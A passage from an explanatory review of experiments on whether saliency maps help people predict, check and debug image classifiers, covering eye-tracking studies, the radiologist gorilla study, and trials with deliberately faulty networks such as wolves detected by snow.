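3. They classified it once more and then drew an outline around the relevant area with the mouse.

The share of the photograph that at least one participant looked at or outlined varied greatly:

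| | Lighthouses and windmills | Offices and dining rooms | Deserts and wheat fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spontaneous gaze | 11.0% | 18.5% | 22.6% |
| Deliberate gaze | 9.1% | 20.9% | 26.2% |
| Drawn outline | 14.3% | 73.7% | 60.5% |

For an image of a lighthouse, all three methods produced a small area, because participants agreed on what mattered. For an image of an office, some participants outlined the computer screen, some the desk area and some almost the whole room. One large outline is enough to raise these percentages, so they partly reflect disagreement between participants.

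The researchers took the 5% of each photograph that each method weighted most heavily and measured how much of that area two methods shared. Spontaneous gaze and drawn outlines shared 57% of this area for lighthouses and windmills, 36% for indoor scenes and 17% for landscapes. Asking people to outline the important part of a landscape such as a desert will therefore produce a largely different "human" region from tracking their eyes.

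Distraction explains part of the difference. People looked at boats near a lighthouse and towards the centre of a landscape even when nothing informative was there, but their outlines did not show these habits. Outlines have problems too, since people may not know which parts of an image they used. In a desert, some outlined all the sand and others an arbitrary patch.

These differences affect conclusions about the network, because the human standard it resembles most can depend on the type of scene and the measure used. For lighthouses and windmills, its Grad-CAM maps shared 53% of their area with the outlines, but only 40% with spontaneous gaze. For landscapes, the overlap was 6% with the outlines and 13% with spontaneous gaze, although this difference was not statistically significant. A second measure, the correlation between complete maps, put the outlines closer to Grad-CAM for every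 kind of scene.

Telling people to look deliberately at relevant areas changed little about where they looked. The two gaze conditions shared 66% of their most-viewed area for lighthouses and windmills and 44% for landscapes. Müller and colleagues explain that people classifying a scene already look for its relevant parts. They contrast this with a 2022 pilot experiment in which people either viewed images freely or explained why an image matched its label. Free viewers looked widely, often at irrelevant objects, while those explaining the label concentrated on the key features. The contrast suggests that changing people's task affects where they look more than adding an instruction to the same task.

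Participants always did the three tasks in the same order, so they had already seen every photograph twice when they drew their outlines. This familiarity may account for some of the differences. The participants also never saw the network's maps, and nobody asked them to judge the network.

### A gorilla among lung nodules

People can miss things in plain view, so where they look is only part of the problem. Inattentional blindness is the failure to notice a visible but unexpected object while attending to another task. In the best-known demonstration, by Simons and Chabris, people watch a video and count the passes that one basketball team makes. About halfway through, someone in a gorilla suit walks into the middle of the scene, pounds their chest and leaves. About half of the viewers miss the gorilla, but hardly anyone misses it when watching without counting.

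In 2013, Drew and colleagues asked 24 radiologists to search stacks of CT images for lung nodules, small spots that can be a sign of cancer, and inserted a picture of a gorilla into several images. Although the gorilla was much larger than a nodule, 20 of the 24 did not notice it. Eye tracking showed that most of these 20 had looked directly at where it was. A heatmap of their gaze would have suggested that they had seen the gorilla.

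Expertise offered limited protection. *The invisible 800-pound gorilla* reports that none of the novices in the same experiment noticed the gorilla, and that skilled basketball players are more likely than novices to notice the one in the video. But the paper mainly argues that expertise can also increase inattentional blindness, so it would be unwise to count on experienced reviewers to notice anomalies.

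Only a few studies have looked at this in radiology. *Inattentional blindness in medicine*, a review, found five papers, some using objects that no doctor would expect and others using findings that mattered for the patient, such as a large breast mass. According to *Eye Movements in Medical Image Perception*, radiologists learn to detect significant findings outside the purpose of the scan and may have specific search strategies for them. They would not be looking for a cartoon gorilla, so the 83% figure can't be used to estimate how often they miss real findings.

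Radiologists do miss abnormalities, though, and the instructions they are given appear to affect this too. In a 2022 study by Garg and colleagues, neuroradiologists doing routine readings of MRI scans from 60 patients with known lesions missed lesions in 21 of them. Two radiologists told to look for that type of lesion found at least one in an average of 55.5 patients. This suggests that people overlook fewer abnormalities of a given kind when they are looking for that kind, although the misses are not strictly inattentional blindness, because neuroradiologists know that lesions can occur.

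### A gorilla in a dataset

In *A hypothesis is a liability*, Yanai and Lercher (2020) hid a gorilla in a dataset instead of a picture. They invented the body mass index and daily step count of 1,786 people so that plotting steps against body mass index would show a waving gorilla. They gave students the data in two files, one for men and one for women. Some students were asked to test three hypotheses, for example that men and women differed in their average number of steps, and then say whether they could conclude anything else. The others were asked only what they concluded from the data.

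Students without a hypothesis were more likely to find the gorilla, with an odds ratio of 4.8. Yanai and Lercher describe them as almost five times more likely to find it, but the ratio compares odds rather than probabilities. If 25% of the students with hypotheses had found it, for example, an odds ratio of 4.8 would mean that about 62% of the other group did, which is about two and a half times the rate. Chance is an unlikely explanation for the difference (p = 0.034), but the size of the effect is very uncertain because the comparison included only 33 students.

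The cause differs from that in the CT experiment. Students could answer the specific questions without plotting the data, and those with hypotheses very often skipped the plot. Those who skipped it never had the gorilla in view. Students with hypotheses were also more likely to skip the exercise or give up early, though this difference was not significant in a comparison of 44 students. Yanai and Lercher's result is therefore evidence that a narrow question can lead people to stop investigating too soon, not evidence of inattentional blindness.

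### From gorillas to heatmaps

Neither experiment showed viewers a picture of what a model uses, so the results are relevant to saliency maps only by analogy. How good the analogy is depends on the reviewer's task.

The parallel with the gorilla experiment is closest in an image-focused task. When a radiologist consults a heatmap while deciding whether an X-ray shows pneumonia, her search is demanding, and a hospital tag highlighted in the corner is irrelevant to it. Like the gorilla, the tag could be in full view, and she could even fixate on it, without noticing it. In an AI-focused task, the highlight on the tag is exactly what the reviewer should judge. If she knows that some highlights may be suspicious, she will devote some attention to that possibility, and psychologists would no longer call a miss inattentional blindness.

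How an object is displayed also affects whether viewers notice it. The gorilla in the CT images had no marking, whereas a heatmap puts its brightest colours on the regions with the highest scores. In a 2001 computerised version of the gorilla task, people who tracked black shapes and ignored white ones were more likely to notice an unexpected object if it was dark grey than light grey. By the same logic, a reviewer who scans for red patches should be quite likely to notice a red tag. The reviewer is more likely to miss the tag if it is only faintly coloured, or if they check whether the lungs are red and stop there.

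Repetition should also help, because a spurious signal may appear in dozens of maps, and a reviewer who notices it once can look for it in the rest. But to detect the fault, she must also recognise what the highlight implies. One participant, for example, saw a red full stop but found it implausible that a full stop could matter. Eye-tracking cannot distinguish a reviewer who never noticed the tag from one who noticed it and dismissed it, so the experimenter has to ask.

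The closest parallel to the dataset experiment comes earlier, when a developer decides which maps to make. Someone who wants to confirm that a network uses the lungs may compute maps for a few pneumonia cases, find the lungs highlighted and stop. If the tag stands out only in maps of healthy patients, or of patients from another hospital, the developer never sees that evidence. Starting with a broader question might prevent this, whereas a better colour scale would not.

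These experiments suggest that reviewers with a narrow task will overlook more spurious signals than reviewers who know what might be wrong. Experiments with warned and unwarned reviewers of models can test this prediction directly. The 83% figure and the odds ratio of 4.8 do not apply to people who inspect heatmaps, so neither can be used as a miss rate for faulty models.

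## Experiments on predicting and checking a model's answers

Two experimental designs use people's answers to test what they learned about a model from a saliency map, whereas eye-tracking can show only that they looked at the map. In a prediction experiment, people study some of a model's decisions and then predict its output for a new image. In a checking experiment, they see the model's output and decide whether it is correct.

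People need to know something about a network to predict when it will mistake one kind of fox for another, so prediction is an AI-focused task. Someone who recognises foxes can check the network's answer from the photograph alone. This makes checking closer to an image-focused task, even when researchers use it to test whether people understand the model.

In a prediction experiment, a map of the image people are asked about can give away the model's answer without teaching them how the model works. Im, Andreas and Zhou (2023), in *Evaluating the Utility of Model Explanations for Model Development*, describe an extreme case in which the map highlights the upper half of the picture whenever a bird detector finds a bird and the lower half whenever it doesn't. Anyone who spotted this rule could predict every answer without knowing how the detector works. For this reason, several researchers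 show maps only for the examples that people learn from.

The experiments below date from 2019 to 2024 and mostly use convolutional networks of that period.

### Will the network find the cat?

In *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020), Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues asked 64 people with a technical background whether a network would detect a cat or a horse in each of 14 photographs. Before each prediction, participants studied 12 similar photographs with the network's results: six correct detections, three missed animals and three false detections. Half of the participants also saw LRP maps of these examples, and half, assigned independently, saw bar charts of the network's scores. Nobody saw a map of the photograph they were asked about.

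Participants with maps predicted 60.7% of the answers correctly, compared with 55.1% for those without maps (p = 0.045). The bar charts made no significant difference, and neither aid changed how confident people were. The network reported the animal in 10 of the 14 photographs, correctly in six and wrongly in four. Someone who always answered "yes" would therefore have scored 71%, more than either group, although participants did not know the mix of photographs.

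Participants' wrong predictions were mostly about cases where the network made a mistake. Across all groups, they predicted 79.4% of the correct detections, but only 46.9% of the false detections and 36.7% of the missed animals. They expected the network to be right in 67.3% of cases, but it was right in 42.9%. In their conclusion, Alqaraawi and colleagues give higher figures for the two kinds of mistake, 49.2% and 43.8%, apparently for people who saw maps. If so, nearly all the benefit of the maps came from helping people predict the network's mistakes. However, the researchers caution that their design does not support conclusions about separate kinds of outcome.

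For each photograph, participants also named two or three features they thought the network was sensitive to. The researchers sorted these into features of the animal and its equipment that a map could highlight, such as ears, legs, outline or a saddle, and general attributes, such as background, colour, contrast or blur. Features that a map could highlight made up 83.9% of those named by participants who saw maps and 54.6% of those named by participants who didn't. For horses, participants who saw maps mentioned legs, tail and belly more often, and background and colour less often, than those who didn't.

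So the maps changed people's beliefs about the network by 29 percentage points and improved their predictions by fewer than six. One reason may be that people simply read the features off the maps. The researchers did not test whether the network depended on those features. Even if it did, a map of one photograph doesn't show how far the score would fall if the horse's legs were out of view in another. Blur and poor contrast affect the whole image, so a map cannot highlight them and may lead people to disregard them. When the network misses an animal, the map is often almost empty, which does not help a reader work out what was missing.

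Alqaraawi's doctoral thesis, *Understanding the Role of Explanations in Computer Vision Applications* (2022), includes further experiments and concludes that saliency maps can improve people's predictions, but only moderately.

### Huskies, leaves and foxes

How much a map helps depends partly on what distinguishes the classes. Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, ran the same prediction experiment with three pairs of classes:

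- **Wolves and huskies.** The network relied on the background, such as snow or grass, instead of the animal. The researchers adapted this task from an earlier test by Ribeiro and colleagues.
- **Leaves of two plant families.** The shape of the leaf does not tell the families apart, so laypeople had to find subtler cues such as the veins or the edge.
- **Kit foxes and red foxes.** A widely used network often confuses the two.

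For the wolves and foxes, the researchers chose images so that the network was wrong about half the time. A participant who knew the animals well but not the network would therefore predict its answers badly.

About 240 crowd workers completed each task. They studied five images with the network's answers, predicted its answers for seven new images, and repeated this twice with fresh images. Maps accompanied only the images they studied. Of the eight groups of workers, six saw maps from different attribution methods and one saw no maps. The eighth saw maps from a program that marked whatever stands out visually in the photograph, without using the network. This group was a control for engagement, since any extra picture might make people look harder at the image.

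Colin and colleagues measure the benefit of a method as a ratio:

$$\text{Utility} = \frac{\text{accuracy after studying images with maps}}{\text{accuracy after studying images without maps}}$$

A value above 1 means that the maps helped. The following table gives the underlying accuracies for some of the groups, averaged over the three rounds:

| Shown with the studied images | Wolves and huskies | Leaves | Foxes |
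|---|---|---|---|
| No map | 61.6% | 75.2% | 59.9% |
| Map unrelated to the network | 58.6% | 76.7% | 56.1% |
| Plain gradient | 65.6% | 84.8% | 60.0% |
| SmoothGrad | 74.0% | 85.0% | 55.6% |
| Grad-CAM | 82.5% | 82.6% | 53.7% |

Grad-CAM's utility for wolves and huskies, for example, was 82.5 / 61.6, or 1.34. SmoothGrad and a method that covers patches of the image also helped significantly on this task. The plain gradient, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients helped significantly on the leaves, but no method helped significantly on the foxes.

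The unrelated maps brought no comparable gain on any task, so looking harder cannot alone explain the improvements. Colin and colleagues also suggest that a wrong explanation is worse than none. Their results support this only weakly, because people with unrelated maps scored three or four points lower than people without maps on the animals, but slightly higher on the leaves.

The researchers tested three possible reasons why maps did not help with the foxes. The first was that the fox maps were less faithful, but they did no worse than the others on the common test that covers the highest-scoring pixels. Also, on the two tasks where maps helped, the most faithful methods were among the least useful. The second possible reason was that the fox maps were too complicated. Simpler maps were associated with better predictions for wolves and huskies, but the fox maps were not noticeably more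 complex than the others.

The third possibility fitted better. The researchers compared the highlighted regions of the two classes in each task, using a standard measure of how alike two image patches look to people. The more alike these regions looked, the less the maps helped. This makes sense, because a person who sees a snowy background highlighted can easily name the snow and look for it in the next image. When a fox's ears are highlighted, a person can't tell whether the network responded to how pointed they are, how broad they are or what colour they are, and both species have ears in the same place. In the leaf task, the maps probably directed people to small differences that they could see once they knew where to look.

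The explanation is plausible, but it rests on only three tasks, which also differed in their networks and images. The network's errors cannot be the whole reason, because it was wrong equally often about the wolves and huskies. In his thesis, *Sparks of Explainability*, Fel (2024), one of the researchers, likewise concludes that maps are sufficient to find biases in simple settings but fail in complex ones. He proposes concept-based explanations as a remedy.

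The wolf-and-husky result is good evidence that maps can help people learn a rule based on a spurious signal. But participants only had to predict the network's answers, and nobody asked them whether the network was fit for use.

### Naming the wrong label

In another experiment, maps made people's predictions worse. Shen and Huang (2020), in *How Useful Are the Machine-Generated Interpretations to General Users?*, showed crowd workers photographs that a network had misclassified and told them the correct label. The workers had to pick the network's wrong label from five options, four of which the researchers drew at random from about 1,000 labels. Some workers also saw five maps of each photograph: one from Grad-CAM, one from SmoothGrad, and three from Extremal Perturbation, which searches for the most important 20%, 40% or 50% of the image and blacks out the rest.

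In the first experiment, workers chose the right option 81% of the time without maps and 73% with them. The two conditions used different photographs, and many workers took part in both. Shen and Huang therefore repeated the comparison with the same 200 photographs in both conditions and separate groups of workers. Accuracy was lower overall, but workers still did better without maps (73%) than with them (63%).

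The researchers also sorted the errors by their likely cause. The results of the second experiment, leaving out six photographs whose official label was probably wrong, were:

| Likely cause of the network's error | Photographs | Without maps | With maps |
|---|---|---|---|
| The object resembles another class | 112 | 84% | 66% |
| The surroundings suggest another class | 18 | 59% | 41% |
| The photograph contains several objects | 20 | 71% | 74% |
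| The network used only part of the object | 44 | 52% | 57% |

Only the first two differences were significant. The second is more worrying for anyone looking for spurious signals. In one of these errors, the network answered "shower curtain" for a bathroom that had none, and a map that highlighted the bathroom fittings should have made its reasoning easier to guess. But with only 18 photographs, the size of the effect is uncertain.

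Shen and Huang leave the cause open. The task may have been easy to do without understanding the network. If a worker knows the correct label and four of the five options are random, choosing the option that looks most like the photograph will usually work. Five maps with blacked-out areas may have distracted workers from this strategy. The experiment shows that maps did not help people guess isolated errors. It does not show whether people could learn from maps over time how a network tends to behave, because the workers had no training phase like the one that Colin and colleagues provided.

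### A map designed to give away the answer

These weak results could come from poor maps or from the difficulty of using any map. To separate these explanations, Im and colleagues used simple rules to draw artificial maps that revealed what participants needed to know. They recruited 43 people with some experience of machine learning and excluded one. The remaining 42 did two tasks in seven groups of only about six people. One group saw no maps. Each of the others saw one kind of map (SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM or artificial), either only during training or throughout.

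In the first task, participants compared two networks that were supposed to detect buses and trains. One worked as intended, but the researchers had trained the other on photographs in which cars, vans and trucks counted as the target, so it was in effect a car detector. After seeing 32 examples, participants answered 15 questions about which network would do better, mostly on individual images.

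If a network predicted a bus or train, its artificial map highlighted a vehicle or, if the image had none, a rectangular region. If it predicted neither, the map highlighted a different object. When the two networks agreed, the more confident one had the brighter map. A person who understood these rules could have answered every question about an individual image by comparing the two maps.

Participants without maps answered 67.8% of the questions correctly. Those shown artificial maps scored 72.2% if they saw them only during training and 75.6% if they saw them throughout, but neither gain was significant. With SmoothGrad maps, participants scored 80.0% when they saw them only during training and 48.9% when they saw them throughout, which suggests the results are noisy. With six people per group, the experiment could not have detected a modest benefit. But it shows that people failed to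 use most of the information available in the artificial maps, because even 75.6%, give or take nine points, is far below a perfect score.

The artificial maps may have helped people describe the networks. Five of the 12 people who saw them mentioned that one network mistook cars for the target, compared with one of the six without maps and three of the 24 with SmoothGrad or Grad-CAM. Yet the people who saw artificial maps did not choose significantly better. Im and colleagues suggest that others had also noticed this mistake but did not think it was the main difference between the networks.

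In the second task, the maps seem to have made people's descriptions worse. Participants predicted whether a bus-and-train detector's answer would change when a large area of the image was blurred. If the network had reported no bus or train in the sharp image, blurring did not change its answer. Five of the six people without maps described this simple pattern, but only four of the 12 with artificial maps and three of the 24 with real ones did. One person who saw Grad-CAM maps thought the main problem was vehicles photographed at an angle. The groups are tiny, but the result suggests that studying individual maps can distract people from patterns in the network's answers.

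### Accepting or rejecting a label

For a checking experiment, Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, recruited 320 laypeople. Each saw 30 photographs with the network's label and its confidence in that label, and decided whether the label was correct. Before each question, they read a short definition of the label and saw three typical photographs of that class. One group had no further help. The others also saw one of the following:

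- a Grad-CAM map
- an Extremal Perturbation map
- a map from a separate program that finds the main object in a photograph without using the classifier
- the three "nearest neighbours", meaning the training photographs of the predicted class that the network represents most similarly to the one in question

Half of the participants judged photographs from ImageNet, a collection of 1,000 everyday classes, and the other half judged dogs of 120 breeds. A third of the labels were correct and a third were ordinary mistakes. The rest were mistakes that the researchers had provoked with adversarial changes, small alterations to the pixels that people hardly notice but that fool the network. The average accuracies were:

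| Shown with the label | ImageNet | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence score only | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Score and Grad-CAM | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Score and Extremal Perturbation | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Score and main-object map | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Score and nearest neighbours | 76.1% | 57.2% |

On ImageNet, Grad-CAM added only 0.14 percentage points (72.58% against 72.44%), and none of the three kinds of map differed significantly from the others. Nearest neighbours did significantly better than Grad-CAM and the main-object map. Unlike a map, they let people compare the photograph with other images. For example, the network labelled a photograph of a bee-eater "lorikeet", and the neighbours showed parrots with a distinct blue and orange pattern that the bird in the photograph lacked.

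On dog images, Extremal Perturbation and nearest neighbours made people significantly worse, while the small drop with Grad-CAM could be due to chance. All five groups did worse than if they had rejected every label, which would have been right about two thirds of the time. The neighbours probably failed because they showed a breed almost identical to the true one, and most people cannot tell the two apart.

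The results change when they are weighted to match ordinary use, with no adversarial images and mostly correct labels. Nguyen and colleagues compared people with an automatic rule that accepts a label whenever the network's confidence is above a fixed threshold. On ImageNet, the rule was right 80.8% of the time, people with only the confidence score 84.8%, and people with maps up to 88.8%. Maps therefore appeared to help with everyday objects. But all three kinds improved on the rule by about six to eight points, including the main-object map, which contains no information about the classifier, so the benefit need not come from insight into the network. On dogs, people with maps did worse than the rule (81.1%), while people with nearest neighbours did better (82.9%).

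Machine-learning researchers familiar with the methods also did better with nearest neighbours than with Grad-CAM maps. In a small follow-up on ImageNet, the six given nearest neighbours averaged 76.7%, and the five given Grad-CAM maps averaged 68.0%.

Nguyen and colleagues also tested whether people made better decisions with maps that fit the object more closely. The correlation between fit and people's accuracy was never above 0.22 and usually near zero, which is another reason to doubt benchmarks that score maps by how well they cover the object.

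### Doctors with maps, text or both

Doctors know more about medical images than laypeople do, so a map might help them more. Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024), in *Fool Me Once?*, tested this with 85 doctors and medical students who had training in reading chest X-rays but were not specialist radiologists. Each participant judged 80 X-rays. Software suggested a finding for each X-ray, such as pneumonia, and the participant said whether it was definitely present, maybe present or not present. The suggestions were right 70% of the time.

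Every participant saw 20 X-rays in each of four conditions: no explanation, a Grad-CAM map, a written explanation, and both together. The written explanations came from a model trained on radiology reports and described the location and appearance of the evidence. Three experienced radiologists rated how much correct clinical information each explanation contained, on a scale from 1 to 7. These ratings don't measure whether an explanation is faithful to the model.

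Across all cases, participants' accuracy did not differ significantly among the four conditions. When the software was wrong, however, participants with only a written explanation were 6.2 percentage points less accurate than those with a map and 7.3 points less accurate than those with both. Participants with only a written explanation agreed with the software 67.3% of the time, compared with an average of 63.8% for the other explanations.

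Explanations helped when their quality matched that of the advice. This meant either a medically sound explanation of correct advice or a poor explanation of wrong advice, which revealed the error. In these cases, combining maps with text worked best, beating maps alone by 4.5 points and text alone by 7.1. When a poor explanation accompanied correct advice or a sound one accompanied wrong advice, maps lowered accuracy by 4.9 points compared with no explanation. Some of these differences were only just significant, but the overall pattern is plausible, because a map can help people judge advice only if the map's quality is a clue to whether the advice is right.

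Participants nevertheless ranked written explanations highest and maps lowest. They also estimated that the model with maps was 17% less accurate than the one with text, although the same classifier made all the suggestions. Their preference for text may partly explain why they relied on it too much.

In an earlier clinical experiment, Sayres and colleagues (2019) studied the grading of diabetic retinopathy, a disease of the retina caused by diabetes. According to *A Survey on Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Techniques*, readers graded the disease more accurately when they saw the model's predicted grades and heatmaps. *Explainable Deep Learning Models in Medical Image Analysis*, another review, adds that the assistance slowed ophthalmologists down at first, but that they became faster and more confident with practice. However, the assistance made grading less accurate for patients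 without the disease, because it led readers to overdiagnose.

Heatmaps may contribute to such errors because the usual rescaling makes the highest-scoring spot look bright even if every score is close to zero. A doctor may search that spot for damage and mistake a harmless irregularity for a lesion. The reviews do not show whether this happened, and the predicted grades could also have misled doctors.

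Kayser and colleagues mention two other experiments with chest X-rays. Gaube and colleagues (2023) found that visual explanations improved the diagnoses of doctors who were not specialists in the task, while Tang and colleagues (2023) found that maps of suspected lung nodules did not improve performance. Neither result shows whether doctors could tell from the map that a model was faulty.

### How a well-placed map supports a wrong answer

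In the chest X-ray trial, wrong advice was most dangerous when it came with a medically sound explanation. In one case, the software incorrectly suggested bleeding in the lungs, and the radiologists rated its explanations highly. More participants agreed with this suggestion when they saw an explanation than when they saw none. Across the trial, medically sound written explanations raised agreement with wrong advice by 10.1%.

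A map can have this effect without showing anything false. Suppose an X-ray has a cloudy area in the left lung, which the software calls pneumonia but is really bleeding. The map highlights the cloudy area. A doctor looks there, sees that something is wrong and feels she has confirmed the advice. But she has confirmed only the location, and both diagnoses would explain a highlight there. To catch the error, she would have to ask whether the cloudiness looks more like pneumonia or bleeding, and the map doesn't help with that.

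Nguyen and colleagues found a similar result with adversarial photographs of dogs. People shown a map or nearest neighbours tended to accept the wrong breed more often than people shown only the confidence score. The maps typically highlighted a large part of the dog's body, which would have fit the correct breed just as well.

The more often wrong answers come with well-placed maps, the less such a map should reassure a reader. If a model is right in 70 of 100 cases, and its map is well placed in 80% of the right cases and 60% of the wrong ones, then 56 right answers and 18 wrong ones come with a well-placed map. Seeing such a map should raise a reader's confidence in the answer from 70% to 56 / 74, or about 76%. If the map always highlights the main object, whether the label is right or wrong, it should not raise confidence at all.

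People may also trust an answer more just because it comes with an explanation. Alqaraawi and colleagues cite an experiment by Lai and Tan in which people tried to spot fake reviews with a machine's help. Highlighting words increased their trust in the machine's predictions, even when the highlights were random. Nguyen and colleagues found that people accepted more labels when shown most kinds of explanation, and they cite a similar result by Bansal and colleagues for text. The exception was the main-object map, which made people reject more labels.

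This tendency can look like a benefit or a harm depending on which cases the experimenter chooses. Imagine a reader who accepts 80% of a model's right answers and 40% of its wrong ones. An explanation makes her more agreeable, so that she now accepts 90% and 50%. Her accuracy changes as follows:

| Share of the model's answers that are right | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
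| 90% | 78% | 86% |
| 50% | 70% | 70% |
| One third | 67% | 63% |

The reader behaves the same way in all three rows. This may partly explain why nearest neighbours did much worse than the confidence score on dogs when two thirds of the labels were wrong, but better than every other method when the weighting reflected ordinary use. An experimenter who reports only overall accuracy on a mostly reliable model could mistake such a rise in agreement for better judgment. Separate figures for right and wrong answers would show that the reader now accepts ten more of every hundred wrong answers.

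## Experiments with deliberately faulty models

To measure how often reviewers catch a faulty model, researchers need models whose faults they already know. Faults discovered in real systems are a poor basis for this, because nobody knows how many similar faults reviewers have missed. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) mentions networks that diagnosed pneumonia from hospital identifiers, and others that predicted sheet metal quality from production speed rather than the forces applied. In most of the experiments below, researchers instead built the fault in themselves.

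Researchers who add a spurious signal to the training data have to check that the network really uses it before they count a reviewer's approval as a miss. A network trained on X-rays with hospital tags may still have learned to use the lungs, and a reviewer who approves it would then be right. The survey distinguishes a spurious correlation, which exists in the data, from a shortcut, which arises only if a model relies on that correlation.

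To catch a fault from a saliency map, a reviewer has to notice something odd in the map, identify what the network relies on, and reject the model. Reviewers may notice a bright patch in a corner without realising that it is a hospital tag, or identify the tag and still approve the model. They can also reject a faulty model without learning anything from the map, because the model's answers are obviously wrong. Experiments therefore need to measure noticing, identifying and rejecting separately, but few measure all three.

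### Wolves in the snow

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin ran the best-known test in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), the paper that introduced LIME. They trained a simple classifier on 20 photographs, chosen so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 other photographs, it labelled the animal a wolf if there was snow or a light background at the bottom and a husky otherwise, whatever the animal looked like.

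The participants were 27 graduate students who had taken at least one graduate course in machine learning. They first saw ten photographs with the classifier's answers, eight of them correct. The classifier had mislabeled a husky in snow and a wolf without snow. The students said whether they trusted the classifier to work well in the real world, why, and how they thought it told the animals apart. Then they saw the same photographs with LIME maps and answered the same questions. Three independent evaluators read the answers and decided by majority whether each student had mentioned snow, the background or something equivalent.

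| | Before seeing maps | After seeing maps |
|---|---|---|
| Named snow or the background | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |

This experiment measured both whether students named the snow and whether they distrusted the classifier, and some did one without the other. Before seeing the maps, 17 students distrusted the classifier but only 12 named the snow, so at least five distrusted it for some other reason, perhaps because two of its ten answers were wrong. After seeing the maps, three students still trusted it, although only two had failed to name the snow. At least one student must therefore have recognised that the classifier relied on the snow and trusted it anyway.

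The rise from 12 to 25 is large, but it's unclear how much of it came from the maps, because no control group looked at the photographs a second time without them. Nearly half of the students had already thought of snow, and others might have done so on a second look, since both errors pointed to it. Repeating the questions right after showing people something new also hints that their answers should change. Nobody judged a sound classifier, so the experiment has no false-alarm rate.

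The fault was also very easy to find, because snow is familiar, fills much of the picture and determined every answer. When Colin and colleagues adapted the task, maps again helped with wolves and huskies, but not with two species of fox.

Ribeiro and colleagues also tested people on a fault they had not planted. A classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" had learned to rely on authors' names and information in the headers. The researchers trained a second version after removing many of these words by hand. The original was more accurate on posts from the same collection (94.0% against 88.6%), but the cleaned version was more accurate on religious and atheist websites (69.0% against 57.3%).

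Crowd workers saw explanations from both classifiers side by side and chose the classifier that would do better in the real world. The explanations covered six posts, with up to six important words for each. Workers were good at this with every type of explanation tested, even though the worse classifier had higher accuracy on the original collection. They did better when software picked posts that together covered many important words than when it picked posts at random.

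This choice is easier than judging a single model, because a worker only has to see that one list of words looks worse than the other. Words are also easier to interpret than patches of a photograph, because a highlighted author's name needs no further description.

### Would you sell this dog classifier?

In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) compared models that had several kinds of fault with a sound model. They recruited 54 people through a university mailing list, and more than 80% of them reported experience with machine learning. The participants played quality testers at a company that sells animal classifiers, whose product was a network that recognised ten dog breeds.

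After a short guide to the breeds, participants saw photographs of dogs with the network's answers and saliency maps. They rated whether the network was ready for sale, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"), and gave a reason, either by choosing one of four prepared answers or by writing their own. The maps came from the plain gradient, SmoothGrad or Integrated Gradients. Besides a sound network, participants judged four faulty conditions:

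- **Spurious background.** The researchers gave each breed its own background in all training photographs, such as a canyon for beagles, a highway for pugs and snow for Great Pyrenees. Participants saw the dogs on these same backgrounds.
- **Wrong labels.** The researchers randomised all the breed labels before training, so the network had no chance to learn the breeds.
- **Re-initialised weights.** They replaced the learned weights in the last layer of a trained network with random ones.
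- **Unfamiliar inputs.** They applied a sound network to breeds that it had never seen. It could only answer with one of its ten breeds, so it was bound to be wrong.

The median ratings for the sound network and two of the faulty ones were:

| | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound network | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Spurious background | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Wrong labels | 1 | 2 | 1 |

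The median for SmoothGrad with wrong labels is doubtful, because the paper's appendix gives a mean of 1.31, which is impossible if at least half of the ratings were 2 or higher. The medians for SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients may have been swapped, but participants clearly rejected the network either way. They also rejected the network with re-initialised weights and the one applied to unfamiliar breeds. In these two conditions, the type of map made no significant difference to the ratings.

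Participants mostly cited the network's wrong answers as their reason for these rejections and rarely mentioned the maps. This was sensible, because someone who can see that a pug is not a Saint Bernard doesn't need a map to know the network has failed. An ordinary accuracy test would also reveal all three faults.

The maps may also have contained little information about the models' faults. In a separate experiment without participants, Adebayo and colleagues trained a network to tell birds from dogs using photographs with 10% of the labels wrong. They compared its maps for the mislabelled photographs with maps for the same photographs from a network trained on the correct labels. For every method tested, the similarity was between 0.73 and 0.99 on a scale where 1 means identical, so even a careful reader would have struggled to find the fault from the maps.

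The spurious background is the more informative test because a network that has learned to associate pugs with highways should recognise a pug on a highway, so its answers would not reveal the fault. To confirm that a network can learn this kind of rule, the researchers trained another one on birds against a sky and dogs against a bamboo forest. When they showed it the backgrounds without any animals, it still gave the matching answer 97% of the time.

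With each type of map, most participants said that the spurious network's map did not highlight the part of the image they expected. Yet their ratings varied widely, and some still recommended the network for sale. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that people failed to identify defective models from the maps and relied mainly on the models' predictions.

For two of the three maps, this is too pessimistic. The mean ratings in the appendix were:

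| | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound network | 3.88 | 3.77 | 2.81 |
| Spurious background | 2.35 | 1.98 | 3.05 |
| Difference | −1.53 | −1.79 | +0.24 |

With gradient and SmoothGrad maps, participants rated the spurious network more than 1.5 points lower than the sound one on a five-point scale. This is a large difference for a fault that the networks' answers should not have revealed. With Integrated Gradients, participants rated the spurious network slightly higher, and they gave even the sound network lukewarm ratings. If a method's maps look unconvincing even for a sound network, an odd map is not a reason to suspect a particular network.

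No group rated the networks without maps, so the lower ratings may partly be due to the photographs. A pug pasted onto a highway looks strange, and an alert tester might suspect the backgrounds without seeing a map. This was probably not the main cause, because strange photographs should also have lowered the ratings with Integrated Gradients.

The reasons participants gave are also weak evidence that they could name the fault. They chose from prepared sentences, and a participant could choose the one about the map highlighting the wrong place without being able to say that the network identifies pugs by the highway. They could also choose it because they thought the mapping software was poor. The experiment therefore tested whether people noticed a problem, with some prompting, and whether they rejected the network, but not whether they could name the fault.

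Adebayo and colleagues caution that people may have relied on the predictions because they know about dogs. It is unclear what people would do in an unfamiliar field. An auditor who can't read X-rays can't tell that a diagnosis is wrong, which makes the map more important and harder to judge.

### A border that participants knew about

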